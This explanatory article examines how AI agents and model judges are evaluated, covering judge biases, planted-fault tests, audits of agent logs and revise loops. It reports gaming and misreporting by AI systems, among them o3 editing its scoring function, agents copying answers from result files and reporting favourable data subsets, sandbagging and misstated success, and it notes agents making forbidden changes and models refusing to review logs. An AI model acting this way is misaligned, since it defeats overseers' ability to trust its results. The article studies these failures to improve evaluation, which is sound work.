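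METR asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they reviewed 296 patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR found that the maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that this share ranged from half to two thirds depending on the model.

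Maintainers also reject some patches written by people, and two maintainers might disagree about the same patch. METR therefore had them review human-written patches too and adjusted the results for the noise in their decisions. The estimate of roughly half already includes this adjustment.

On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. Their reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to unrelated parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem. Code quality depends partly on each project's standards, and no ordinary test would detect when it is poor. The other two are faults in how the program works, so better tests could catch at least some of them.

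METR concludes that a reader who takes a benchmark score at face value may overestimate how useful an agent is without human feedback or further work on how people use it. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments from a reviewer and revise the patch. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

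The same benchmark can also be too strict. In its audits, OpenAI found that some of the tests reject valid repairs. These errors don't simply cancel out. METR's estimate covers only patches that passed, so it doesn't show how many failed patches maintainers would have accepted. A score of 60% could therefore include many patches that maintainers would reject and exclude some that they would accept.

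A similar gap appears in web research. In *EVIDENT*, an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 87% of the English tasks, but it completed only 56% while also seeing the required evidence and keeping its claims within what that evidence showed. In one task, it recommended an online course as suitable for beginners without opening the course's page. The advice may well have been right, but Nam and colleagues count such answers as unsupported because prices, dates and course details change. They acknowledge that this standard may be too harsh on answers that combine evidence with common sense.

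### Expert comparisons in GDPval

Much professional work is impossible to write a test for. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has 1,320 tasks based on real work by experienced professionals, such as a report or a plan. For its main measure, an expert in the field sees the request, any reference files and two finished pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. The expert chooses the better one without knowing which is which.

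In METR's review, a maintainer decides whether a patch is good enough to use, whereas *GDPval* compares a model's work with a professional's. A model's report could therefore win even if a client would reject both reports, or lose to an excellent report and still be usable. An employer deciding whether to rely on the work needs to know both whether it is usable and how it compares with a professional's.

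Expert reviews are expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automatic grader and offers it for 220 tasks it has made public. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of notes on the results, reports that the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other.

A small gap in agreement doesn't rule out a consistent bias toward one style or one developer's models. According to the notes, the GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, a pattern described there as self-bias. Lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, because good work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the grader chose OpenAI's work more often than the experts did.

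OpenAI calls the grader experimental. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the *GDPval* team as saying they "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders". A developer could reasonably use the grader to find large differences between drafts of the same system. When an OpenAI model and a competitor's model perform about equally well, any bias in the grader could exceed the difference between them, so experts would still need to review a sample of both models' work.

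## Experiments that plant known faults

Comparing a judge with people is expensive, and the people can be wrong. Researchers can test a judge without human labels by taking a trial they know is correct and changing one thing in it. The judge's verdict should change if the edit introduces a real fault and stay the same if the edit is irrelevant, such as swapping the order in which the judge reads two answers.

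For about fifty years, software engineers have planted bugs in working programs to see whether their tests catch them. The experiments below test a judge in the same way. Evaluators also plant faults in the logs of live agents, and they test agents themselves with tasks that no honest agent can pass.

### A support desk with 400 labelled trials

For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi built a simulated support desk for an online shop. A fixed script acts as the agent, so its behaviour is correct by design. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the exact amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. A second program changes one step and replays the edited sequence in a fresh environment, so every tool result matches what the agent did. The refund tool works even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility,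 so the agent can break the rules and still issue the right refund.

The experiment used 100 clean trials and 50 trials with each of six faults. Two judges built on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, graded them. One received only the request and the final reply, while the other received every step and instructions to check each one.

In studies of planted faults, a judge's **recall** is the share of faulty trials that it flags. This is the same measure as specificity in the earlier sections, because flagging a trial means failing it. A false alarm, where the judge flags a trial that has no fault, is therefore a false fail.

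| Planted fault | Outcome | Reply | Recall, reply-only judge | Recall, step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | Correct | Unchanged | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Correct | Unchanged | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Correct in half the trials | Unchanged | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Wrong | Unchanged | 76% | 100% |
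| Stops before refunding or passing the case on | Wrong | Changed | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Changed | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, because it receives exactly the same text as it does for the clean trial. It flagged three quarters of the unauthorised refunds, but it also flagged 33 of the 100 clean trials, including 23 of the 34 in which the customer was due a refund. The two faults with recall above 70% are the two that can occur only in refund trials, which the judge often flagged even without a fault.

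### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi separates fault detection from a general tendency to flag trials by using **paired discrimination**, the judge's flag rate on faulty trials minus its flag rate on their clean originals. The reply-only judge flagged 50% of the replies with an invented promise and 34% of the same replies without it, a paired discrimination of 16 percentage points. Its paired discrimination is zero for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged.

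Recall can be high even if a judge ignores its input. A smaller judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 trials, for a recall of 99%, but it also flagged every clean trial, and its paired discrimination was about −1 point. Recall can also change when detection doesn't. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but its paired discrimination was zero both times.

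Separating faults by their effect on the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because the raw flag rates can still overstate how well a judge notices serious errors. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. Subtracting the flag rates on the clean originals leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, all from the two faults that change the reply.

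The step-checking judge didn't flag any clean trials, so its recall is a fair measure of what it detected. It missed most of the invented promises. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 trials between them. When the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned, the judge found all six steps correct and passed the trial. An airline that uses a judge like this should add a separate question about whether the records support each statement in the final message.

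The judge's score depended on its instructions as well as the evidence it saw. In a follow-up, a judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply scored 69 points on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, compared with 100 for a judge told to check each step. These figures come from one small model and one simulated shop, so they may not apply to stronger judges. A judge that sees only the reply would still score zero on these faults, whatever the model, because its input is the same with and without the fault.

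### The order of two answers

Researchers test for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that model judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, because it was longer or because they had written it themselves. Swapping the order of two answers changed 25 to 50% of verdicts in the early studies that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) cite in *Reliability without Validity*.

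Some judges also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without any cue. If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and a plain repeat changes 4%, the effect of the citation is 8 percentage points. They count an effect as a bias only if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 5 points.

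They tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run. When the answers swapped places, the 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdict, but all eight typed decision models did.

Norman and colleagues report less reassuring results. They tested 21 judges released up to April 2026 and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family, and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Despite its bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most consistent judges when given the same pair again.

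The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found only a slight order effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chat answers (4.1 points). In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries and chose the second in 794 of the 795 cases where it chose the same position both times. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, when the judge couldn't call a tie.

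Summaries may be harder to judge because the two candidates are often about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that judges are least consistent on close pairs, and that these pairs also matter least for deciding which system is better overall. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, one answer in each pair was known to be better. That probably made the order matter less, although the pairs were still hard enough to reveal the typed decision models' sensitivity to it. An evaluator can avoid relying on any of these results by running each comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the judge's preference changes.

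### Length, tone and confident wording

A test for length preference needs an answer that is longer but no better. *BabelJudge* (2026) makes one by repeating sentences from the original. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on padded answers and also on truncated ones, where the longer version is more complete. All the judges usually preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. Gemini and Llama models favoured padding, Claude slightly penalised it, and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

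Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. The two results can both be right, because they used ordinary answers, where a longer answer may have more content or just more words, while a padding test adds only words. The early claim that model judges prefer longer answers is too general for current models, but a developer can't assume that a particular judge will ignore padding.

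Tone had a much larger effect on the typed decision models. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing its conclusion, and a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Several of these models also favoured an answer when told in the prompt that most people preferred it. The 2026 language models were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

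The effect of confident wording is harder to isolate. To test confidence and authority, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) takes questions with known answers and has a language model strengthen the wrong answer, for example with invented citations and scholarly jargon, and weaken the right one. The test is demanding, but because both answers change at once, a wrong verdict doesn't show which change caused it. The airline could run a cleaner test on a trial in which the booking is still active, using two false messages, "I think your booking is cancelled" and "Your booking is now fully cancelled." The judge should fail both. If it passes only the second, the confident wording is the cause.

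### Judges that favour their own family's work

Tests of self-preference need another source of truth, because nobody can change who wrote an answer and keep everything else the same. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a hidden test for a piece of code. They took only the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often each of 12 judges wrongly marked them as met. To avoid counting general leniency as bias, they divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

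On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high ratio doesn't mean that a judge makes many errors. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20, but so does one with rates of 1% and 0.05%. A model may also wrongly pass some of its own failures because it misread the problem when it wrote the code and misreads it again when grading. Whatever the reason, these errors make the model's score too high.

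On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they graded one answer against yes/no criteria. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting all the answers in one style also reduced it, which suggests that judges respond partly to a familiar style.

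Criteria that need judgement leave more room for bias. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about four. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference grades came from a vote of five other model judges rather than from doctors or a program. The two Claude judges graded their own answers slightly more harshly than other models' answers. Self-preference in 2026 is real but varies by judge and task, and the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that has no agent in the comparison.

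### Searching agent logs for misconduct

Companies also want to use models to search agents' logs for reward hacking. To test how well this works, METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts. It includes 103 cases in which an agent cheated unprompted. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the recorded reasoning. People reviewed all the positive cases and 1,014 of the harmless ones.

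*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case they caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs.

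Catching more misconduct meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

The results depend heavily on which harmless logs the auditor has to dismiss. An agent that tries hard and fails can look more like a cheat than one that succeeds. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures and honest successes separately, and finds that a more capable model is better at telling cheating from honest failure. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw the task, the transcript and the score flagged only 35% of the trials with reward hacking but 62.5% of the legitimate ones. The sample was small, and *BenchShield* attributes the result to missing evidence, because a transcript doesn't show whether the grader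 could be tricked. But with missing evidence alone, a model would flag both groups about equally often, so something in the legitimate transcripts probably misled it.

### Why a 5% false-alarm rate can swamp reviewers

Suppose an auditor catches 95% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of harmless logs. The table shows what happens when it reads 10,000 logs.

| Logs with misconduct | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
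|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| 2% | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| 0.2% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |

The auditor is equally good in every row, but when misconduct is rare, it has many more harmless logs to flag by mistake. A rate of 2% is realistic for some behaviours. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. At that rate, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each flag would need 113 hours, 82 of them on false alarms. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9%.

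A small test can't show that a judge's false-alarm rate is very low. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of trials had faults, the share of its flags that were correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1% would take about 370 clean trials with no false alarms.

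False alarms matter less for estimating how common misconduct is, because the Rogan–Gladen correction can subtract them. In the 2% row, the auditor flags 6.8% of logs, and the correction gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 4%, the corrected estimate is 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the estimate is 0.9%. Hall and Thompson's more optimistic conclusion therefore holds only if someone has measured the false-alarm rate precisely on logs like the ones under review.

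### Whether real failures look like planted ones

A planted fault shows whether a judge can detect that fault, but not how often real agents make it or whether the judge would recognise it in a less tidy form.

Mohammadi checked this by having Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 trials at the same support desk. The rule checker found faults in 13 trials, all of them cases of stopping too early. A rerun of the step-checking judge had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, but it caught only six of these 13. In a planted early stop, the agent tells the customer that it is still looking into the request. In the seven real cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a finished answer. Thirteen cases from one model are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they show how a planted fault can be easier to catch than a real fault of the same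 kind.

MALT has similar limits. METR warns that its prompted sandbagging is often obvious, and that a model could sandbag more subtly. METR found the natural cheating through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the collection probably contains few cases that are hard to notice. A high detection rate on MALT therefore covers only cheating that someone had already found. METR also says that the number of cases in the collection doesn't indicate how common such behaviour is.

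The airline can make its planted faults more realistic by copying mistakes from its own agent's failed trials, including the wording of the replies. It would still need people to read a random sample of unflagged trials, because the planted faults only cover kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

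## What happens when the agent revises its work to satisfy a judge

Mistakes by a judge that grades finished work affect only the score, but an inner judge's mistakes also affect the work, because the agent revises it in response to the verdict.

### How the loop works

Most revise loops follow the same steps:

1. The agent writes a draft.
2. The judge scores the draft and explains what is wrong with it.
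3. If the score reaches a threshold, or the agent has used all its attempts, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the agent revises the draft using the judge's comments, and the loop returns to step 2.

Letting an agent revise its work until the judge passes it inflates the judge's score, even if the agent does nothing to exploit the judge. Suppose the airline's agent gets a request right half the time, and each revision is a fresh attempt with the same odds. The airline's judge passes 92.5% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong ones, so it passes about 660 of 1,000 first drafts, of which about 460 are correct. With up to five attempts per trial, the judge's pass rate rises from 66% to more than 99%, while the true success rate rises from 50% to about 70%.

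The airline can't fix this with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge has already passed nearly all the remaining failures and would probably pass them again, so its specificity on these drafts is close to zero instead of 60%. Evaluators have to get the reported score from an outside grader that makes different mistakes, and calibrate that grader on final drafts.

An agent can also use the results of many tasks to revise its own instructions or harness. Wrongly approving a new instruction can do more harm than wrongly approving one message to a customer, because the agent will follow that instruction with every later customer. The new instructions may also suit only the tasks that the agent practised on.

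### Early experiments

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. Scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points on average. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43% with specific comments, 31% with generic ones and 0% with none.

Revision raised maths scores by at most 0.2 points, because the model rarely detected its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The largest gain, 49 points, came in a dialogue task where GPT-4 wrote, criticised and revised the replies, and also chose which replies were better. Its choices correlated with people's, but it was still grading replies that had been revised to meet its own criticism.

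In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent got its feedback from the environment. After each attempt, it wrote a summary of the result and read it before trying again. This raised success on AlfWorld, a set of decision-making tasks, by 22 points over 12 rounds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the reported gains depended on information the agent wouldn't normally have. Several experiments, including *Reflexion*'s question-answering tests, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without that help, accuracy fell:

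| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of revision | Revision that stops at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Huang, Chen and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons. Revision uses several model calls, so it should be compared with a majority vote among independent answers that use the same number of calls. On maths problems, a debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In one *Self-Refine* task, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt had. When the first prompt included the full requirements, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered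 the score to 75.1%. Current models reason much better than these did, but an evaluator testing a revise loop still needs to rule out all three explanations.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared scores from the model judge guiding the revisions with scores from people. They started with 23 college application essays and had a model play both author and judge for five rounds of editing. Three people then scored each version from 1 to 10 using the judge's rubric, without seeing the other versions.

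With GPT-3.5, the judge and people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above people's, which fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and people's scores for its later drafts rose.

Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the editing history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the inner judge's scores and the human scores was largest when author and judge had both seen the last three rounds. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one had seen more rounds than the other. This suggests that the shared history caused much of the inflation, so at a minimum, an outside grader should see only the final work. The experiment covered one kind of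 writing and two older models, and a fresh copy could still miss the same flaws as the inner judge.

### When revision helps

In March 2026, Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran described a harness that builds whole applications with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator opens it in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on what would count as finished. The stage for the level editor in a video game-making application had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

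Rajasekaran gave the game maker request to this harness and to a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced one that Rajasekaran could play, at more than 20 times the cost. This was one comparison, and the harness also had a planner and far more computing time, so it doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The evaluator's reports are more direct evidence of its contribution. For example, it reported that the record button in a music program switched on but captured no sound.

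At first the evaluator often found a real fault and then approved the work anyway. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs to find disagreements with its verdicts, then changed the prompt. This calibrated the evaluator to one person's judgement, without a separate sample to check the result.

The harness also designed websites, with 5 to 15 rounds of revision each. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. A developer should therefore keep every version and have an outside grader choose among them. Including the grading criteria in the generator's prompt improved even the first drafts, so some of the benefit came from clearer instructions rather than revision, as in the *Self-Refine* task.

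When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was no longer needed for work the generator could do reliably alone but still helped with harder parts.

The evaluator was useful because it gave the generator information it lacked, such as what happened when somebody pressed a button. But feedback from running code can mislead if the test is narrower than the goal. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang, studied agents that repeatedly revised code to raise its score. The measured score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems.

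### A field report on loops that went wrong

Vansh Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from September 2026, covers several months of loops in which an optimiser model rewrote a model's instructions. The harness tested each new version, and the loop kept the best-scoring one. The evidence comes from ten test suites, nine on contracts and other legal documents and one in which a judge rates the quality of 54 collections of code.

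Wahi groups the failures into four classes by where the error arose. The report counts eleven failures, although its list has twelve entries:

| Source of the error | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Leniency | Gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and hid its errors |
| Judge | Wrong priorities | Failed an agent for reporting a forbidden three-year term instead of a stray semicolon |
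| Judge | Rigid wording | Failed a correct explanation that lacked an expected phrase |
| Judge | Score before reasons | Chose a rating first, then wrote reasons to fit it |
| Harness or metric | Default rating | Turned unreadable replies into a rating of 3 |
| Harness or metric | Format crash | Crashed on correct answers that arrived as a list |
| Harness or metric | Text-overlap rule | Failed correct quotations that left out standard wording |
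| Reference labels | Inverted labels | Marked faulty clauses as acceptable after an import error |
| Reference labels | Impossible case | Required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a violation |
| Reward hacking | Copied answers | Agents read the expected answers in saved result files |
| Reward hacking | Imitated wording | Passes for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but agents found defects no more precisely |
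| Reward hacking | Fitted the tuning sample | A judge matched 80% of labels on 15 collections of code but 52% on all 54 |

The default rating led the loop to select a useless prompt as the best version. The optimiser had replaced the code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge wrote prose without any ratings. The harness couldn't parse this and recorded a 3 for every quality. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale.

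Agents scored 100% on six suites by copying answers from result files that earlier runs had left accessible. After Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them, the agent scored 68.1% on one suite of 47 contract cases and between 35% and 89% on the other five. Removing tools can itself lower a score, though. In one run without the tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a file.

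The inverted labels did lasting damage to the agent's instructions. In one case, the agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the contract was wrongly labelled acceptable. The agent would have lost a point in a one-off evaluation, but in the loop the optimiser treated the correct report as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge. Four rounds of changes to its prompt reduced the number of exact matches with the reference ratings from 25 of 54 to 23. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number to 28, but that is only three more than at the start, and each count comes from a single run. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 collections, and a model tuned to agree with them had rated the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that most of the measured agreement is therefore between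 two models.

### Remedies and their limits

Wahi concludes that the judge should advise but not decide. In the revised system, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. Only a separate coordinating agent can open files, run tests or apply the change, and it works in an environment without saved answers.

Before the Teacher sees a draft, a program checks it against fixed rules. For example, the program rejects a draft that adds more than one example, tells the agent to search for files, or breaks the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection. If the draft passes both reviews, the coordinator applies it, reruns the practice cases, and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

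The larger suites also have held-out cases, which the three models never see. The coordinator looks only at the overall pass rate on them, so details of individual failures can't influence the next draft. In the largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 practice cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement is general, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

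The last safeguard, which Wahi calls a canary, is a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from the impossible full-stop case, which exposed the copied answers because the cheating agents passed it. The airline could add a task whose expected answer is a booking number that appears nowhere in the agent's environment. An agent that gives this number has almost certainly seen the answer file. A perfect score would then trigger an investigation, but an agent that copied only some of the answers could go undetected.

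In about 50 rounds, the safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for testing every change, even if the Teacher approves it. The count of 13 is less certain because it includes the placeholder incident, which only a human audit caught, according to another part of the report.

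Wahi doesn't compare the same loops with and without the safeguards, so the report can't show how much the safeguards improved the final agents. In the suites where agents write free-form answers, a model judge also determines the pass rate, so the final decision still depends on a judge. The drafting model retains the Teacher's objections for up to three attempts, and Wahi warns that an accepted draft may be better suited to that Teacher without being a better draft.

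### Gates that didn't stop forbidden changes

The airline's inner judge, which checks each cancellation before it takes effect, is an example of a gate. Im, whose comparison of graders appears above, also used the τ²-bench trials to test three gates, adding one at a time:

- **Verification:** A second model checks each proposed change to the database and records any objection, but the change still goes ahead.
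- **Correction:** The agent receives the objection and can revise the change up to twice. The last version goes ahead even if the second model still objects.
- **Stopping:** If the second model still objects after those revisions, the harness blocks the change and ends the trial.

Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 trials, 58 of them in the airline tasks. Im compared these trials with matching ones that had all three gates. For airline agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, 11 pairs had a forbidden change only in the trial without gates, and four had one only in the trial with them. For GPT-4.1, there were nine pairs of each kind. Neither difference was statistically significant.

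The gates may have done harm in the retail tasks. In 17 pairs, GPT-4.1 made the right decision about whether to change the database in the run without gates but not in the run with them. The reverse happened in four pairs. This difference wasn't significant either after Im corrected for running eight tests.

Im traced two of the retail failures to the evidence the second model received. To save space, the harness sent it at most the last 20 messages and cut each to 800 characters. If the result was still too long, it sent only eight. In one trial, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool result, so the second model never saw it and kept rejecting a valid request. In the other, the shortened record left out the step in which the customer had proved her identity. About 59% of retail tool results exceeded the 800-character limit, compared with 28% in the airline tasks.

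Im didn't correct the fault and repeat the experiment, so its share of the overall result is unknown. The fault explains why the gates rejected valid requests better than it explains why they let forbidden ones through. Another possible cause is the second model, GPT-4.1 mini, which had passed every forbidden change in the labelled sample when Im used it as a judge. The airline should therefore test its inner judge on both allowed and forbidden cancellations, using exactly the evidence it will receive in service.

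### Keeping the final test outside the loop

Two projects from 2026 let agents revise freely but take the reported score from a test that the agents can't see.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve published scientific models, such as one that estimates flows in a power grid. In a pilot, the agents worked with the original code and data and reported their own scores. They gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data.

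For the full testbed, Agent4Sci, Zhong and colleagues split the work among three agents. The first improves the model but never sees the test data. The second runs the finished model on that data, and the third audits the records for cheating. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, improved on the published results by 10.4% on average across 20 benchmarks. In the pilot, auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating. In the full testbed, the auditors flagged no runs, which is good evidence that the new design stopped the tricks seen in the pilot. But Zhong and colleagues also repaired the code and the data splits, so the result doesn't show how much separating the agents contributed.

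On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published result. The smallest of these gains was 1.1%, and picking the best of four agents makes it more likely that a small gain will appear by chance.

Zhong and colleagues then gave two agents extra instructions, including an hourly self-review in which the agents checked whether they were trying new ideas or only adjusting settings. The average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. The agents were scored on test data they hadn't seen, so learning to please a judge couldn't alone explain the increase. But the agents also received advice on finding ideas and managing experiments, so self-review may explain only part of it. Codex did worse with the extra instructions on the power-grid task, going from 4.6% better than the published model to 12.8% worse.

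*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can improve an agent harness. Each of nine models revised a simple harness for a fixed agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, over up to 20 rounds and could test its changes on 160 visible tasks. The evaluators then froze each harness and scored it on 448 other tasks.

The original harness scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 45.8, close to the 47.5 that human-built harnesses scored. Most of the improvement came from search tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching and reading the web, and its score on these tasks rose by 32.8 points, compared with 11.0 on general tasks and 3.2 on office tasks.

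Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score on the visible tasks over the whole run, but it finished second on the final test. Huang, Yang and colleagues suggest that it found a good design early and later made harmful changes. An average can also hide a decline on one kind of task. When Qwen3.7-Max revised the harness for another agent model, GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

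Testing a revised harness on separate tasks shows whether it works beyond its practice tasks, but not whether it has been tuned to the judge. In *Evo-Bench*, Qwen3.7-Plus graded all the visible and final tasks that needed a model judge. Tuning to the judge probably doesn't explain the main result, because most of the gain came from search questions with known answers. The ranking of the nine models is less certain, because Huang, Yang and colleagues ran each model once and chose the tasks using harnesses built by four models, three of which took the top three places.

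A single final test also doesn't show whether an improvement lasts. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests agents on new tasks, again after unrelated work, and again when new evidence contradicts a rule they have learned. The airline could similarly extend its cancellation limit from 24 to 48 hours and check whether the agent still follows the old rule.

### Should the judge advise or decide?

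Wahi argues that a judge's opinion should never override a fixed check, because an optimiser will find and exploit the judge's mistakes. This is clearly right for the airline's cancellations, because a program can compare the purchase date with the 24-hour limit, and no argument from the agent will change the result.

The case for giving the judge more authority is that much open-ended work can't be checked by a program. A program can test whether a museum's website loads, but not whether its design is original. Rajasekaran's evaluator could therefore send a design back on its own judgement. Without that feedback, the generator would have had little to guide its revisions. Wahi accepts part of this argument and calls model judges "the only scalable option" for assessing meaning.

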